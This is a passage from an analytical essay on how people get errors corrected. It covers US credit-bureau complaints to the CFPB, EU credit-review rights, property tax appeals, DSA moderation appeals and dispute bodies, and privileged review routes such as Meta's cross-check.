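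The chance of getting relief, which usually means a change to the report, came to depend heavily on the credit bureau. Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and under 1% in 2025, ProPublica found. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate did not fall similarly. The Trump administration had taken control of the CFPB in February 2025, frozen its investigations and dropped enforcement actions, including one against TransUnion. But Equifax had signed a binding agreement with the agency in January 2025 to reform how it handled disputes.

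This suggests that pressure from a regulator matters more than how well a consumer argues. Relief rates had risen about tenfold between 2020 and the end of the Biden administration, too large an increase to be explained by better arguments alone. But Equifax is only one company, and its agreement did not specifically mention complaints made through the CFPB.

The CFPB gave a more favourable figure in June 2026, announcing that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The two sets of figures can both be right because the number of complaints grew so fast, but nearly all of that relief must have come from Equifax and TransUnion. The agency also found that companies had been defining relief differently, which makes comparisons between bureaus less reliable.

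The bureaus blame much of the growth in complaints on credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. The CFPB also points to social media influencers and AI tools. Some of these complaints are surely abusive, but filters that remove them can remove genuine ones too. The CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus dismissed legitimate complaints because their methods for spotting third parties were too broad.

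The CFPB made it harder to file a complaint in 2026. It announced the changes on 24 June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). People who open an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, which is harder for those who share a phone or often change numbers. They also see a notice to exhaust their dispute rights with the credit bureau before complaining. The agency is considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who have not done so.

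That last change could exclude many people, because the bureaus often have no record of disputes that consumers say they made. Around 90% of complainants say they had already disputed the entry. According to CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases from 2024 to mid-2025 and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure matched or exceeded the consumers' own. If Equifax could return every complaint with no earlier dispute on file, it could turn away more than half of the complainants who say they disputed the entry first. People who kept a certified-mail receipt could object most easily.

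On 14 August the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of what had gone wrong, which they had been able to choose to make public. The agency called the accounts unverified and "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences" (quoted in Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*). That is a fair objection to using them to estimate an error rate, but an auditor would mainly use them to find out why disputes fail. Without the consumer's account, a complaint recorded as "closed with explanation" looks the same whether the credit bureau weighed a court judgment or ignored it.

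### The V.I.P. lists

In May 2011, the New York Times reported that the credit bureaus kept lists of prominent consumers, whose disputes went to specially assigned staff while everyone else's went through the automated system. The National Consumer Law Center has described the same practice. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the three bureaus to confirm or deny it. Fox News reported that Experian said it had no V.I.P. list and Equifax said it had none that gave anyone preferential treatment.

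Whether any bureau does this today remains unknown. An auditor could find out fairly easily, because staff cannot treat a senator's dispute differently unless something in the file or the routing rules identifies it. The auditor would ask for those rules, along with the handling time and reviewer for each dispute, and look for a small group of cases that took an unusual path. Such a list would hardly change the overall correction rate. Its main harm may be that judges and politicians, the people best placed to demand a better system, would never experience the ordinary one. (Whether organisations should offer faster review to those who pay is a separate question.)

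### Asking a lender to look again

A lender can wrongly refuse credit even when the applicant's credit report is accurate, for instance because its software ignored a recent pay rise. Regulation B requires American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them, but it does not require lenders to reconsider. Many card issuers will reconsider if an applicant phones, but they don't have to say so in the refusal letter, so the people who benefit are likely to be those who heard about it from someone else. Lenders also don't have to publish how many people ask for reconsideration or how many succeed.

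Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit gives European consumers a firmer right to human intervention when a lender checks their creditworthiness. They can ask for an explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that refuses someone after an automated assessment must tell them about the right and how to use it. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026.

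Article 18(8) of the directive, in the copy on Lawplayer, applies when the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on such processing. The broader wording closes one of the largest gaps in Article 22. CaixaBank's customers fell outside Article 22 because staff used their own judgement when they granted credit, but a borrower in that position could ask for a review under the directive. She would also not have to show that the lender drew strongly on her score, which is the test in the SCHUFA ruling.

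The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. Applicants have to ask for a review, and the lender that refused the application carries it out. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that the safeguards will help consumers much.

Consumers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private lender, so their rights depend largely on national law. In a presentation on Germany's draft bill, Muller noted that the bill included all the duties on creditworthiness checks but did not specify the duty to explain credit decisions. Two weeks after the rules began to apply, there is no meaningful evidence on who uses them. Regulators could start collecting this evidence now by requiring lenders to record each request for review, its result, and the applicant's income, which lenders already have.

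### Property tax valuations

Researchers have an outside check on whether a property valuation was right, which they lack for credit decisions. American local governments tax homes according to their value, but few homes sell in any one year, so assessors estimate the rest with formulas. Owners receive the valuation and can appeal it. When a home sells, researchers can compare the price with the valuation, whether or not the owner appealed.

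In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Avenancio-León and Howard compared property tax burdens using data on 118 million American homes. They found that among residents of the same taxing area, who face the same tax rate and receive the same services, Black and Hispanic residents had a tax burden 10–13% higher relative to the value of their homes. One cause was that assessors' formulas responded less than buyers do to differences between neighbourhoods, so when buyers pay less for a house because of its surroundings, its assessed value doesn't fall as far as its price.

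Appeals widened the gap. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, Avenancio-León and Howard found that minority owners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically received smaller reductions when they won. These disadvantages multiply across the steps, as in the worked example of groups A and B.

Liu's later study of Cook County agrees with the earlier one about who files appeals but not about who wins them. It found that owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents won more often when they appealed. The results may differ because the studies cover different periods and Liu compared neighbourhoods rather than individual owners. The finding about filing is safer to rely on because the two studies agree on it.

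Even if every owner is equally well informed, owners of expensive homes have more financial reason to appeal. Suppose the assessor overvalues two homes by 10% and the tax rate is 2%. The owner of a $150,000 home overpays by $300 a year, while the owner of a $1 million home overpays by $2,000. Filling out the form takes each of them an evening, and an agent paid a share of the savings will much prefer the second client.

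One owner's successful appeal can also raise the neighbours' taxes. In Cook County, local governments largely decide how much they need to raise and then divide the bill among properties according to value. If two homes, each valued at $200,000, share a bill of $10,000, each owner pays $5,000. If one owner wins a 10% reduction in her valuation, she pays $4,737 and the other owner, who did not appeal and whose valuation has not changed, pays $5,263.

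A county could test whether easier filing narrows the gap. It would send a completed appeal form to a random half of the owners whose valuations look too high compared with recent sales nearby, then compare filings and reductions by neighbourhood. But an assessor who can identify those owners could also correct their valuations without waiting for an appeal. Avenancio-León and Howard proposed a correction that bases valuations on price indexes for small areas, and estimated that it would remove more than half of the inequality.

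### What carries over to credit

Black neighbourhoods file fewer property tax appeals in Cook County but show more disputes on credit reports, so a finding about who appeals in one system may not hold in the other. Incentives may help explain the difference. A lower valuation is worth most to the owner of an expensive home, whereas a corrected credit report is worth most to someone on the edge of being refused. Property owners also receive a valuation whether or not anything is wrong, while many people discover a credit error only after a refusal. Tax appeals also leave out renters, who include many of the poorest households.

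Credit also has no equivalent of the sale price. A refusal is hard to check because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The contents of a credit report are easier to check, because someone can establish whether a debt belongs to the person named. An auditor could draw a random sample of undisputed reports and review them with the consumers, much as the Federal Trade Commission did, but with enough people from each group to compare correction rates.

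Fixing the formula is also preferable for credit reports. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the bureaus match debts to people using seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number, which can put one person's debts on another's report. They also sometimes list people as dead even though their credit cards show regular payments. The Center wants states to require a match on all nine digits and to ban entries that contradict each other. Stricter matching would disadvantage lenders by missing some debts that do belong to the person, but it would protect people who have never looked at their credit report as well as those who write to complain.

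## Counting who appeals platform moderation

Unlike American lenders, the largest online platforms in the European Union have to publish how many people appeal their decisions and how many succeed. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which took full effect in February 2024, requires this and gives users several ways to contest a deleted post, a delisted product or a suspended account. The figures cover tens of millions of appeals every six months but include very little information about the people who file them.

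### From a removed post to an outside reviewer

When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons, including how to challenge the decision. Under Article 20, the user can then file an internal complaint for free, and the platform has to reconsider its decision. People who reported someone else's post and disagree with the platform's answer can complain in the same way. The platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

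Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the DSA lets users contest a decision whether a person or a program made it, even if they lost only a single comment. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the review humans do. TikTok alone decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, about 84,000 a day.

A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, and the user chooses one. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but the body's decisions are not binding, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a guide by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

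Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

### The funnel in the second half of 2025

Platforms used to report their figures in their own formats. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports that follow a common template. Most of the next table comes from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of those reports. The first row comes from *Disarranged Harmonization*, which counted the statements of reasons that eight social media platforms sent to the Commission's public database.

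| July to December 2025 | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of reasons, eight social media platforms | 630 million | |
| Internal complaints decided, very large platforms that gave outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% reversed in full or in part |
| Disputes submitted to out-of-court bodies | 14,989 | |
| Out-of-court disputes decided | 7,770 | 85.5% against the platform |

Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints, and users filed roughly one outside dispute for every 1,800 rejections. Many users whose complaints were rejected had no case or had lost too little to try again, but outside review can still have corrected only a tiny share of the errors that remained after an internal complaint.

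The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million internal appeals since the DSA began to apply and says platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of them, compared with the 39% above. It came out in February, before the deadline for the harmonised reports, so it probably covers mostly earlier periods. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that platforms have become more willing to admit mistakes, because it leaves out Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints and gave no outcomes. If none of those complaints succeeded, the overall rate would be 28%.

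Reversal rates also vary so much between services that an average means little. YouTube reversed 9.6% of complaints, TikTok 46.2%, Amazon 67.1% and the clothing marketplace SHEIN 93.5%. The blog is wrong to call the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate, for the reasons that applied to the appeals log in the worked example. SHEIN's figure could mean that its software makes many mistakes, or that sellers get a listing back as soon as they send a missing document.

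People who report illegal posts seem to do worse. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question to the Commission (Arimont, 2026), cites tests by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Of the internal complaints HateAid filed when platforms declined to act on its reports, 24% succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025. HateAid also found deterrent wording in the reporting process, and cases still undecided after 90 or even 180 days.

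### Trying to calculate a correction rate

The database and the harmonised reports, which should give an auditor at least a rough appeal rate, give two different rates for TikTok. Its 15.4 million complaints amount to 9% of the 169 million statements of reasons it sent to the database, but only 6% of the 259 million own-initiative actions in its report. X reported almost 21 million such actions, none of which appear in the database. This doesn't prove that X failed to notify the users, since notifying a user and filing a copy with the Commission are separate duties. *Disarranged Harmonization* found inconsistencies of this kind at all eight platforms.

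Platforms have to report the precision of their automated moderation, meaning the share of flagged items that break the rules, so it should also be possible to calculate a rough correction rate. But TikTok's figures give a rate of 115%. Its reported precision of 97.6% implies about 6.2 million mistakes across 259 million actions, yet it reversed 7.1 million decisions after complaints.

Something in the data must be wrong or mismatched. Some reversals will have concerned reports that TikTok rejected, or removals from before July, and some may have been wrongly granted. TikTok may also make more mistakes than it measures. The same calculation for YouTube gives about 16%, which looks plausible but depends on the same weak assumptions. Only re-deciding a random sample of removals would settle the matter.

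The reports contain more information about suspensions under Article 23. Platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, and YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them. YouTube decided 7 million complaints in the same six months, so it issued more than one suspension for every five complaints. All the platforms together issued only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports about other people's content.

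Some of these users were surely flooding the system. But someone who has misunderstood a rule and appeals every removal can look much the same, and people reading the rules in a second language are more likely to misunderstand them. The published totals do not show who was suspended. An auditor could re-decide a sample of the removals made while users' complaints were blocked, because those users had no internal way to correct even an obvious mistake.

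### Why platforms "lose" 85.5% of outside disputes

In the first half of 2025, according to the Commission's February release, out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The figure for the following six months, which covers more platforms, was 85.5%, probably because most of the rulings were default decisions, in which the body finds for the user because the platform did not supply the material. Moderation is unlikely to have got that much worse so quickly.

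The best evidence comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin. It started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, the panel Meta created to hear appeals about Facebook and Instagram, as Tech Policy Press (2025) explains. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it made 10,285 decisions:

| Decision | Number | Share |
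|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

The platforms therefore lost 88% of all decisions, but 59% of those where a reviewer saw the content. If other bodies overturn a similar share of the content they see, only about 65% of all rulings would need to be default decisions to produce the 85.5%.

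User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had a similar experience. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. In disputes about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information. Nearly all of those went to the user. When it carried out a substantive legal review, the platform lost 72.1% of the time. (Two of the article's five authors work for User Rights, and the other three for a company that sells moderation software.)

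Even the Appeals Centre's 59% reversal rate comes mostly from cases where people wanted a platform to take content down. Nearly three-quarters of the content its reviewers saw was still online. Reviewers overturned the platform's decision in 63% of these cases, compared with 52% for people whose own post had been removed and 35% for suspended accounts. The last two groups together account for about 720 decisions, of which reviewers overturned just under half. This is the closest figure to a reversal rate for adverse decisions, but it comes from a small and probably unrepresentative group.

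Nobody looks at the case in a default decision, so it doesn't count as human review, and it may not lead to a correction because the platform can ignore it. The Appeals Centre still gets no consistent information about which decisions platforms carry out. User Rights tracks this and found that the final result matched its ruling in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and around 13% at Meta. Users ended up with what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. As with the American credit bureaus, the chance of a correction depends heavily on which company made the mistake.

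### Who gets a reviewer

Hughes (2026), the chief executive of the Appeals Centre, writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that two-thirds of the eligible disputes individuals brought to the Centre were about suspended accounts. Reviewers decided fewer than 150 of these more than 5,000 disputes based on the content. Most concerned Facebook and Instagram, for which Meta supplied the material in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. The users with perhaps the most to lose, including some whose income depended on the account, therefore had less than a 3% chance of an independent person looking at what they had posted.

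Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, and sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile. In other cases they argued that Article 21 did not apply because they had suspended the account for "behaviour". ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by the dispute bodies, says that this argument has excluded thousands of cases. The bodies accept it when someone spreads malware or logs in from a blocked device, but not when a user has lost an account after several posts that each broke a rule, because a reviewer could check each post.

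The dispute bodies' view fits the purpose of the law better, although they have a financial interest in it because the platforms pay them for cases. If repeated violations counted as behaviour, a platform could face outside review for deleting one post but not for deleting ten and closing the account.

Organisations were much more likely to get a reviewer. Three civil society groups (digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium) brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Appeals Centre examined content, over a third of the total. The reason may be access to the content rather than favouritism. These groups were complaining about hate speech that was still online. Reviewers can open a live post from a link even if the platform sends nothing, whereas only the platform can produce a deleted one.

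The groups gained less than this suggests. Reviewers agreed with them 68% of the time, but the Appeals Centre knew of only a handful of cases where the platform then acted. The groups can at least use the rulings as evidence of a pattern when they talk to regulators, one of the advantages Galanter saw in bringing many cases. A suspended user who receives a default decision has only one favourable ruling and often still can't use the account.

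The number of disputes has kept growing. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), published in November, counts 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026. Reviewers overturned 74% of the decisions where they could see the content, up from 59%. Part of the increase comes from scams, because reviewers found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 suspected scam posts that platforms had left up. Reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), so the rate without the scam cases would still be about 71%. Other kinds of dispute must therefore have become more successful too.

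The Appeals Centre still had poor access to the disputed content. More than 19,600 disputes initially looked eligible, about four times the number of decisions that reviewers based on the content. The Centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. Meta had improved somewhat on suspended accounts, but the Centre found that people whose accounts were suspended still often got no meaningful outcome from any platform.

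### Languages and countries

The Appeals Centre accepts disputes about content in most languages spoken in the EU, but users have to fill in the form in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish, seven of the EU's 24 official languages. A Romanian or Greek speaker therefore has to explain in a foreign language why a post in their own language was harmless. Other dispute bodies cover some of the missing languages, including one in Hungary that works only in Hungarian, but users first have to find one that handles their language, platform and type of dispute.

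Countries whose languages the form lacks don't always send fewer disputes per head. Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia sent the most eligible disputes per head, and most people in Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia would have to use the form in a second language. Ireland has both the English form and the Appeals Centre's office, yet it ranked only 15th by number of eligible disputes in the latest report, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026). Ireland's small population partly explains its rank.

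This is weak evidence that language doesn't matter, because organisations can dominate the count in a small country. DigiQ alone may explain Slovakia's position, and Media Diversity Institute Global is based in Belgium. To test for a language barrier, the Appeals Centre would need to separate individuals from organisations and divide their disputes by the number of restrictions in each country rather than by population.

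It is no easier to find out whether enough reviewers speak each language. Platforms report how many moderators they have per language, but they count each moderator once for every language they speak. Meta lists all of its moderators as proficient in English, and some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handle content from outside the EU. YouTube reports 6,024 moderators as "language-agnostic" without explaining what they do. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. The counts also cover moderators in general, so they do not show who reads the complaints.

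Error rates by language would be more useful. Platforms have to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for all 24 languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did so. LinkedIn covered 22 and X seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Moderation may be weaker in smaller languages. digiQ's disputes were mostly about hate speech in Slovak, and reviewers sided with it 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the Polish group. But each group chose which posts to dispute, and digiQ may have chosen more carefully.

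The imbalance is much larger worldwide. Users anywhere can ask Meta's Oversight Board to review a failed appeal, although it takes very few cases. In its first transparency reports, from 2021, the Board estimated that about two-thirds of appeals came from the United States, Canada and Europe. Only a few percent came from Central and South Asia, even though that region includes India, the country with the most Facebook users. The Board did not think this reflected where moderation went wrong, and suspected that users in Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East had more problems with Meta's platforms, not fewer.

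### What platforms tell users

Hughes writes that most people in the EU did not know dispute bodies existed when the first ones opened in 2024. A platform should be able to fix that easily, since it already writes to everyone whose content it restricts. The DSA requires it to mention outside review in the statement of reasons and again when it answers an internal complaint, and to make the information easy to find on its site.

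The dispute bodies' position paper gives examples of platforms failing to tell users clearly that they can turn to a certified dispute body. One platform temporarily suspended a user and referred her only to customer support. Another put a link labelled "Information for people in the EU" under the result of its internal review. Users who clicked it saw a notice that they "may be able to" refer the decision to a certified body, with a link to the Commission's website. According to the paper, small grey text on a grey background would also break EU accessibility rules. TikTok told the dispute bodies in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but did not reply when they followed up in December.

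Some users learn about the right too late for it to help. In another example from the paper, a platform removed a post about a candidate on 26 November, five days before an election, and restored it on 3 December. When the user took the case to a dispute body, the platform refused to take part because the restriction had ended. A successful review could not have made up for the post's absence before the vote, but it could have removed any penalty from the user's record. Such penalties can add up to a suspension.

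These examples come from dispute bodies that want more cases, and they do not show how common each practice is. A regulator could measure that by following the notices as a user would, on every large platform and in every official language, and counting the clicks needed to reach the Commission's list of dispute bodies.

### Who should pay

Under Article 21, the platform pays the dispute body's reasonable fees. Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) explains that the body may charge the user at most a nominal fee, which the platform must refund if the user wins. A user who loses has to pay the platform's costs only if she acted in bad faith.

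*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified bodies, none of which charges users in practice. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary's body dropped a fee of about €10 in March 2026. Users can choose their body, so any body that charges will lose business to the others. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards bodies for the number of cases they handle, since the platform pays regardless of who wins. They write from the industry's perspective, having observed the system through a partnership that runs a working group of platforms on the subject.

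They have a point about incentives. They also draw on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside dispute settlement made a platform's decisions more accurate. Complainants paid a fee that was "not negligible" and got it back only if they won. But the rulings were also binding on the platform, which they are not under the DSA, so the experiment doesn't show how a fee would affect the present system.

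A fee would put off some people with hopeless cases, but also people with good cases who have little money, no bank card or no confidence that they will win. A refund months later would do little to change that. A fee would be especially hard to justify for suspended users, most of whom would be paying for a review that never takes place. Hungary's dispute body could measure the effect by comparing the number and quality of disputes before and after March 2026, and by asking new complainants whether €10 would have stopped them.

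The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026, identifies five problem areas: fees, which decisions users can dispute, how platforms share information, what they tell users, and whether they carry out the rulings. It concludes that the system is "operational and developing" but needs clearer law and better cooperation. Outside researchers carried out the study, which does not judge whether any platform has broken the rules. They consulted dispute bodies, platforms and national regulators, who know the system well, but not users who gave up or never heard of it.

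### What users think of appeals

Better notices would probably bring in more appeals, but they might not make people feel that the process is fair. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios ran a large online experiment on appeals, published in 2020 as *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*. Participants considered an unfavourable moderation decision by an automated system, with one of several forms of appeal or none. They then rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings compared with having no appeal.

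Participants' appeals help explain why. Many disputed the decision itself. Others objected to moderation in general, to the use of automation, or to rules that the platform seemed to apply inconsistently, and a reviewer who can only restore one post cannot resolve those complaints.

The experiment measured perceptions, and a system can correct many errors without being liked, so a platform should not judge its appeals process by satisfaction surveys. The findings also make it harder to predict who will appeal. A user who thinks the whole system is arbitrary may not bother, even with a good case and a simple form, and this distrust may well be more common in groups whose posts the software wrongly flags more often.

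### Income and education

Data on the income and education of people who appeal moderation decisions are scarce. The harmonised reports break complaints down by platform and outcome, and the Appeals Centre adds countries, policies and types of dispute. Neither shows whether a cleaner whose account is removed is as likely to complain as a lawyer. Platforms seldom know their users' income or education, and there are good reasons not to have them collect this information about everyone.

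Platforms could attach a short voluntary survey to a few thousand randomly chosen statements of reasons and have independent reviewers decide the same cases again. They already know each account's language setting and whether its owner pays for a subscription that includes support, such as Meta's, so they could publish complaint and reversal rates for those groups without a survey.

The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Commission invited evidence for an evaluation of the DSA that will cover internal complaints and out-of-court disputes. Adding language and account type to the reporting template would be a modest change that would let outsiders compare groups of users on the same platform for the first time.

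## Finding paid and privileged routes to a human

Some organisations offer a priority route, meaning a faster or better path to a human, to people who pay, spend heavily or are well known. Published appeals figures seldom show these routes, so an auditor has to look for them elsewhere. Breaking complaints down by account type would show whether paying users win more often, but it would miss people whose posts went to a careful reviewer before the platform removed anything, because they have nothing to complain about.

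### Analog privilege

In *Analog Privilege*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque uses the title phrase for the "unearned ability to bypass AI" and deal with people instead. She argues that researchers have mostly studied the people automation harms and have largely overlooked those it spares. For example, software that predicts child mistreatment flags poor families who use Medicaid to pay for mental health care. A family that pays a private therapist for the same treatment stays out of the data. It has no decision to appeal, so its advantage won't appear in appeals records.

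Lévesque's case study on legal services, one of two, is partly a forecast. In Washington, D.C., 95% of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10% of tenants. She expects people who can't afford a lawyer to use software that drafts their arguments, while wealthy clients keep lawyers who use AI for research. She accepts that poor automated help may be better than none, so tenants could be better off than they are now and still fall further behind landlords.

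Her other case study is content moderation, where police forces, like celebrities, get special treatment. Several countries have units that search social media for terrorist and other unwanted posts and report them to platforms through a separate channel. Reports from ordinary users mostly go to software, but at Meta up to three layers of staff may review a report from one of these units, with internal guidance that goes beyond the published rules. Meta removed a drill music video from Instagram this way at the request of London's Metropolitan Police.

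Lévesque treats wealth, fame and state power as separate sources of this privilege. Someone can be rich enough to avoid the welfare system's software but not famous enough to get special treatment on Instagram. She writes that the privilege may follow class and race or cut across them, and that more research is needed on who has it. She also warns that an automated system can be fairer than the people it replaces.

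### How cross-check worked

The best-documented priority route is cross-check, which Meta, then called Facebook, started in 2013. Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021), which asked the Oversight Board for advice, explains that staff kept lists of accounts where a mistaken removal seemed especially risky. The lists included politicians, journalists, human rights organisations and important business partners. When software or a moderator flagged a post from a listed account, the post generally stayed up until someone had looked at it again, while most other users' flagged posts came down immediately.

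From 2020, Facebook sorted most of these cases into three tiers. Contract reviewers handled the lowest tier, and regional specialists handled the middle one. In the highest tier, the specialists worked with a team that knew the policies better and could consider more context. Some users also got a warning and 12 to 48 hours to delete the post without a penalty. Facebook ended that practice in May 2021 because of "equity and legitimacy concerns".

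Until September 2020 most employees could add an account to the cross-check lists, which may be why the lists grew so long. Lévesque, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the number of listed accounts in 2020 at 5.8 million, less than 0.25% of active users. Facebook told the Board that about 550,000 users and other entities were listed on 1 October 2021, while Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* gives about 660,000 for 16 October. The later document's examples of who was listed include high-value advertisers, who are not among the earlier document's examples. Meta included them partly "to protect revenue".

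Up to 90% of the posts queued for the promised human review never reached a reviewer, according to internal documents that Lévesque cites. Facebook did not remove a post until someone had reviewed it, so for those posts, being on the list meant no enforcement at all. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a 2019 internal review that had already called the favouritism "not publicly defensible".

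The Oversight Board reported on Meta's cross-check programme in December 2022, after a whistleblower's documents had made it public. The Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to serve Meta's business than to protect human rights. Decisions took more than five days on average, and flagged posts stayed up in the meantime, when they were likely to spread fastest. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

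Listed users also got reviewers who could apply exceptions and weigh context, which few other users did. Fortune (2022) reported that the Board therefore called Meta's statements that the same policies applied to everyone "misleading". One drawback for listed users was that about a third of the content in the programme could not be appealed to the Board.

Cross-check would distort an audit that began with adverse decisions. When a second reviewer stops a mistaken removal, the listed user never receives a wrong decision, so the benefit doesn't appear in the correction rate. An auditor should instead begin with flagged posts and compare how many harmless ones the platform removed from listed and unlisted accounts.

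### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to clear the backlog, to use reviewers who speak the language wherever possible, and to distinguish accounts it protects for human rights reasons from those it protects for business reasons. It declined to send listed users extra updates about its rules, because that would be "preferential treatment". It also refused to let users apply for the lists, to mark protected politicians and business partners publicly, or to tell people who report a post that it belongs to a protected account. Meta argued that disclosure would attract attackers and people trying to game the system. That risk is serious for a dissident, but it is a weaker reason to conceal the status of a government ministry or a big advertiser.

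The programme's worst features seem to have improved. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023), Meta cut its list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half. The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in half* reports that the cut was 55%, and that Meta also cleared the backlog and shortened the resolution time by 96% for nine cases in ten. But exemption from enforcement is different from extra review, so these figures don't show how many people still have access to a better reviewer.

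Meta has also extended extra review to posts from unlisted accounts. A ranking program selects them by the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the likelihood of a mistake and the number of people the post may reach. But in October 2021, all of cross-check handled only several thousand cases a day. Around that time, Meta made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so fewer than one in 10,000 led to this kind of review.

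Turner (2025) reports in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the teams running cross-check asked the Board in March 2025 how to cover more users. Meta then invested more in a system that sends some cases to several reviewers and follows the majority decision. Its most specialised reviewers kept the sensitive cases, such as those about activism and journalism.

### Spending, subscribing and having an audience

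Advertisers can get special treatment by spending enough. MediaPost describes internal Meta documents from 2023, first reported by the Financial Times, under which advertisers who spent more than $1,500 a day (about $550,000 a year) were "exempt from advertising restrictions", although a human would eventually review their cases. According to GRIP's *Meta defends using “guardrails” to protect its high spending advertisers*, Meta replied that these protections were public knowledge and did not give big spenders free rein. A slow review does not harm an advertiser whose ads keep running and earning money in the meantime.

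YouTube has similarly offered different creators different rules, resources and procedural protections, as Caplan and Gillespie (2020) found in *Tiered Governance and Demonetization*, their study of what happens when the platform stops a video from earning advertising money. In 2017, for example, a channel with fewer than 10,000 subscribers could get a manual review only if the video had at least 1,000 views in the past week. When YouTube explained such tiers poorly, creators developed their own theories about why they had lost money, and Caplan and Gillespie note that some used the uncertainty to accuse the platform of political bias.

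An audience can also help when the formal route fails. Research by Blake Hallinan and colleagues, summarised in Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on YouTube*, describes creators who put pressure on the platform by calling out problems in public. A Financial Times columnist had a similar advantage after Google locked her out of Gmail for supposedly sending spam. Google rejected her repeated appeals without explanation. She then emailed its press office to ask about the issue for an article and had her account back by the end of the day, she writes in a column carried by The Irish Times. Her case suggests that someone at Google could have corrected the mistake much earlier, though one case proves little about the company's appeals in general.

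Meta sells a more direct route through Meta Verified, a subscription that has combined a badge with access to human support since 2023. Before that, NPR reported in 2021 that some users locked out of hacked Facebook accounts had bought the company's $299 virtual reality headset because its customer service could help them get back in. A subscription is less useful to someone whose only account is already suspended, because they would need another account to subscribe. During a wave of disputed Instagram bans in 2025, some subscribers complained that paid support had not helped them. A support agent who can only pass on a message does not provide human review, so an auditor should find out whether Meta's agents can reverse a suspension.

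### Testing what the route buys

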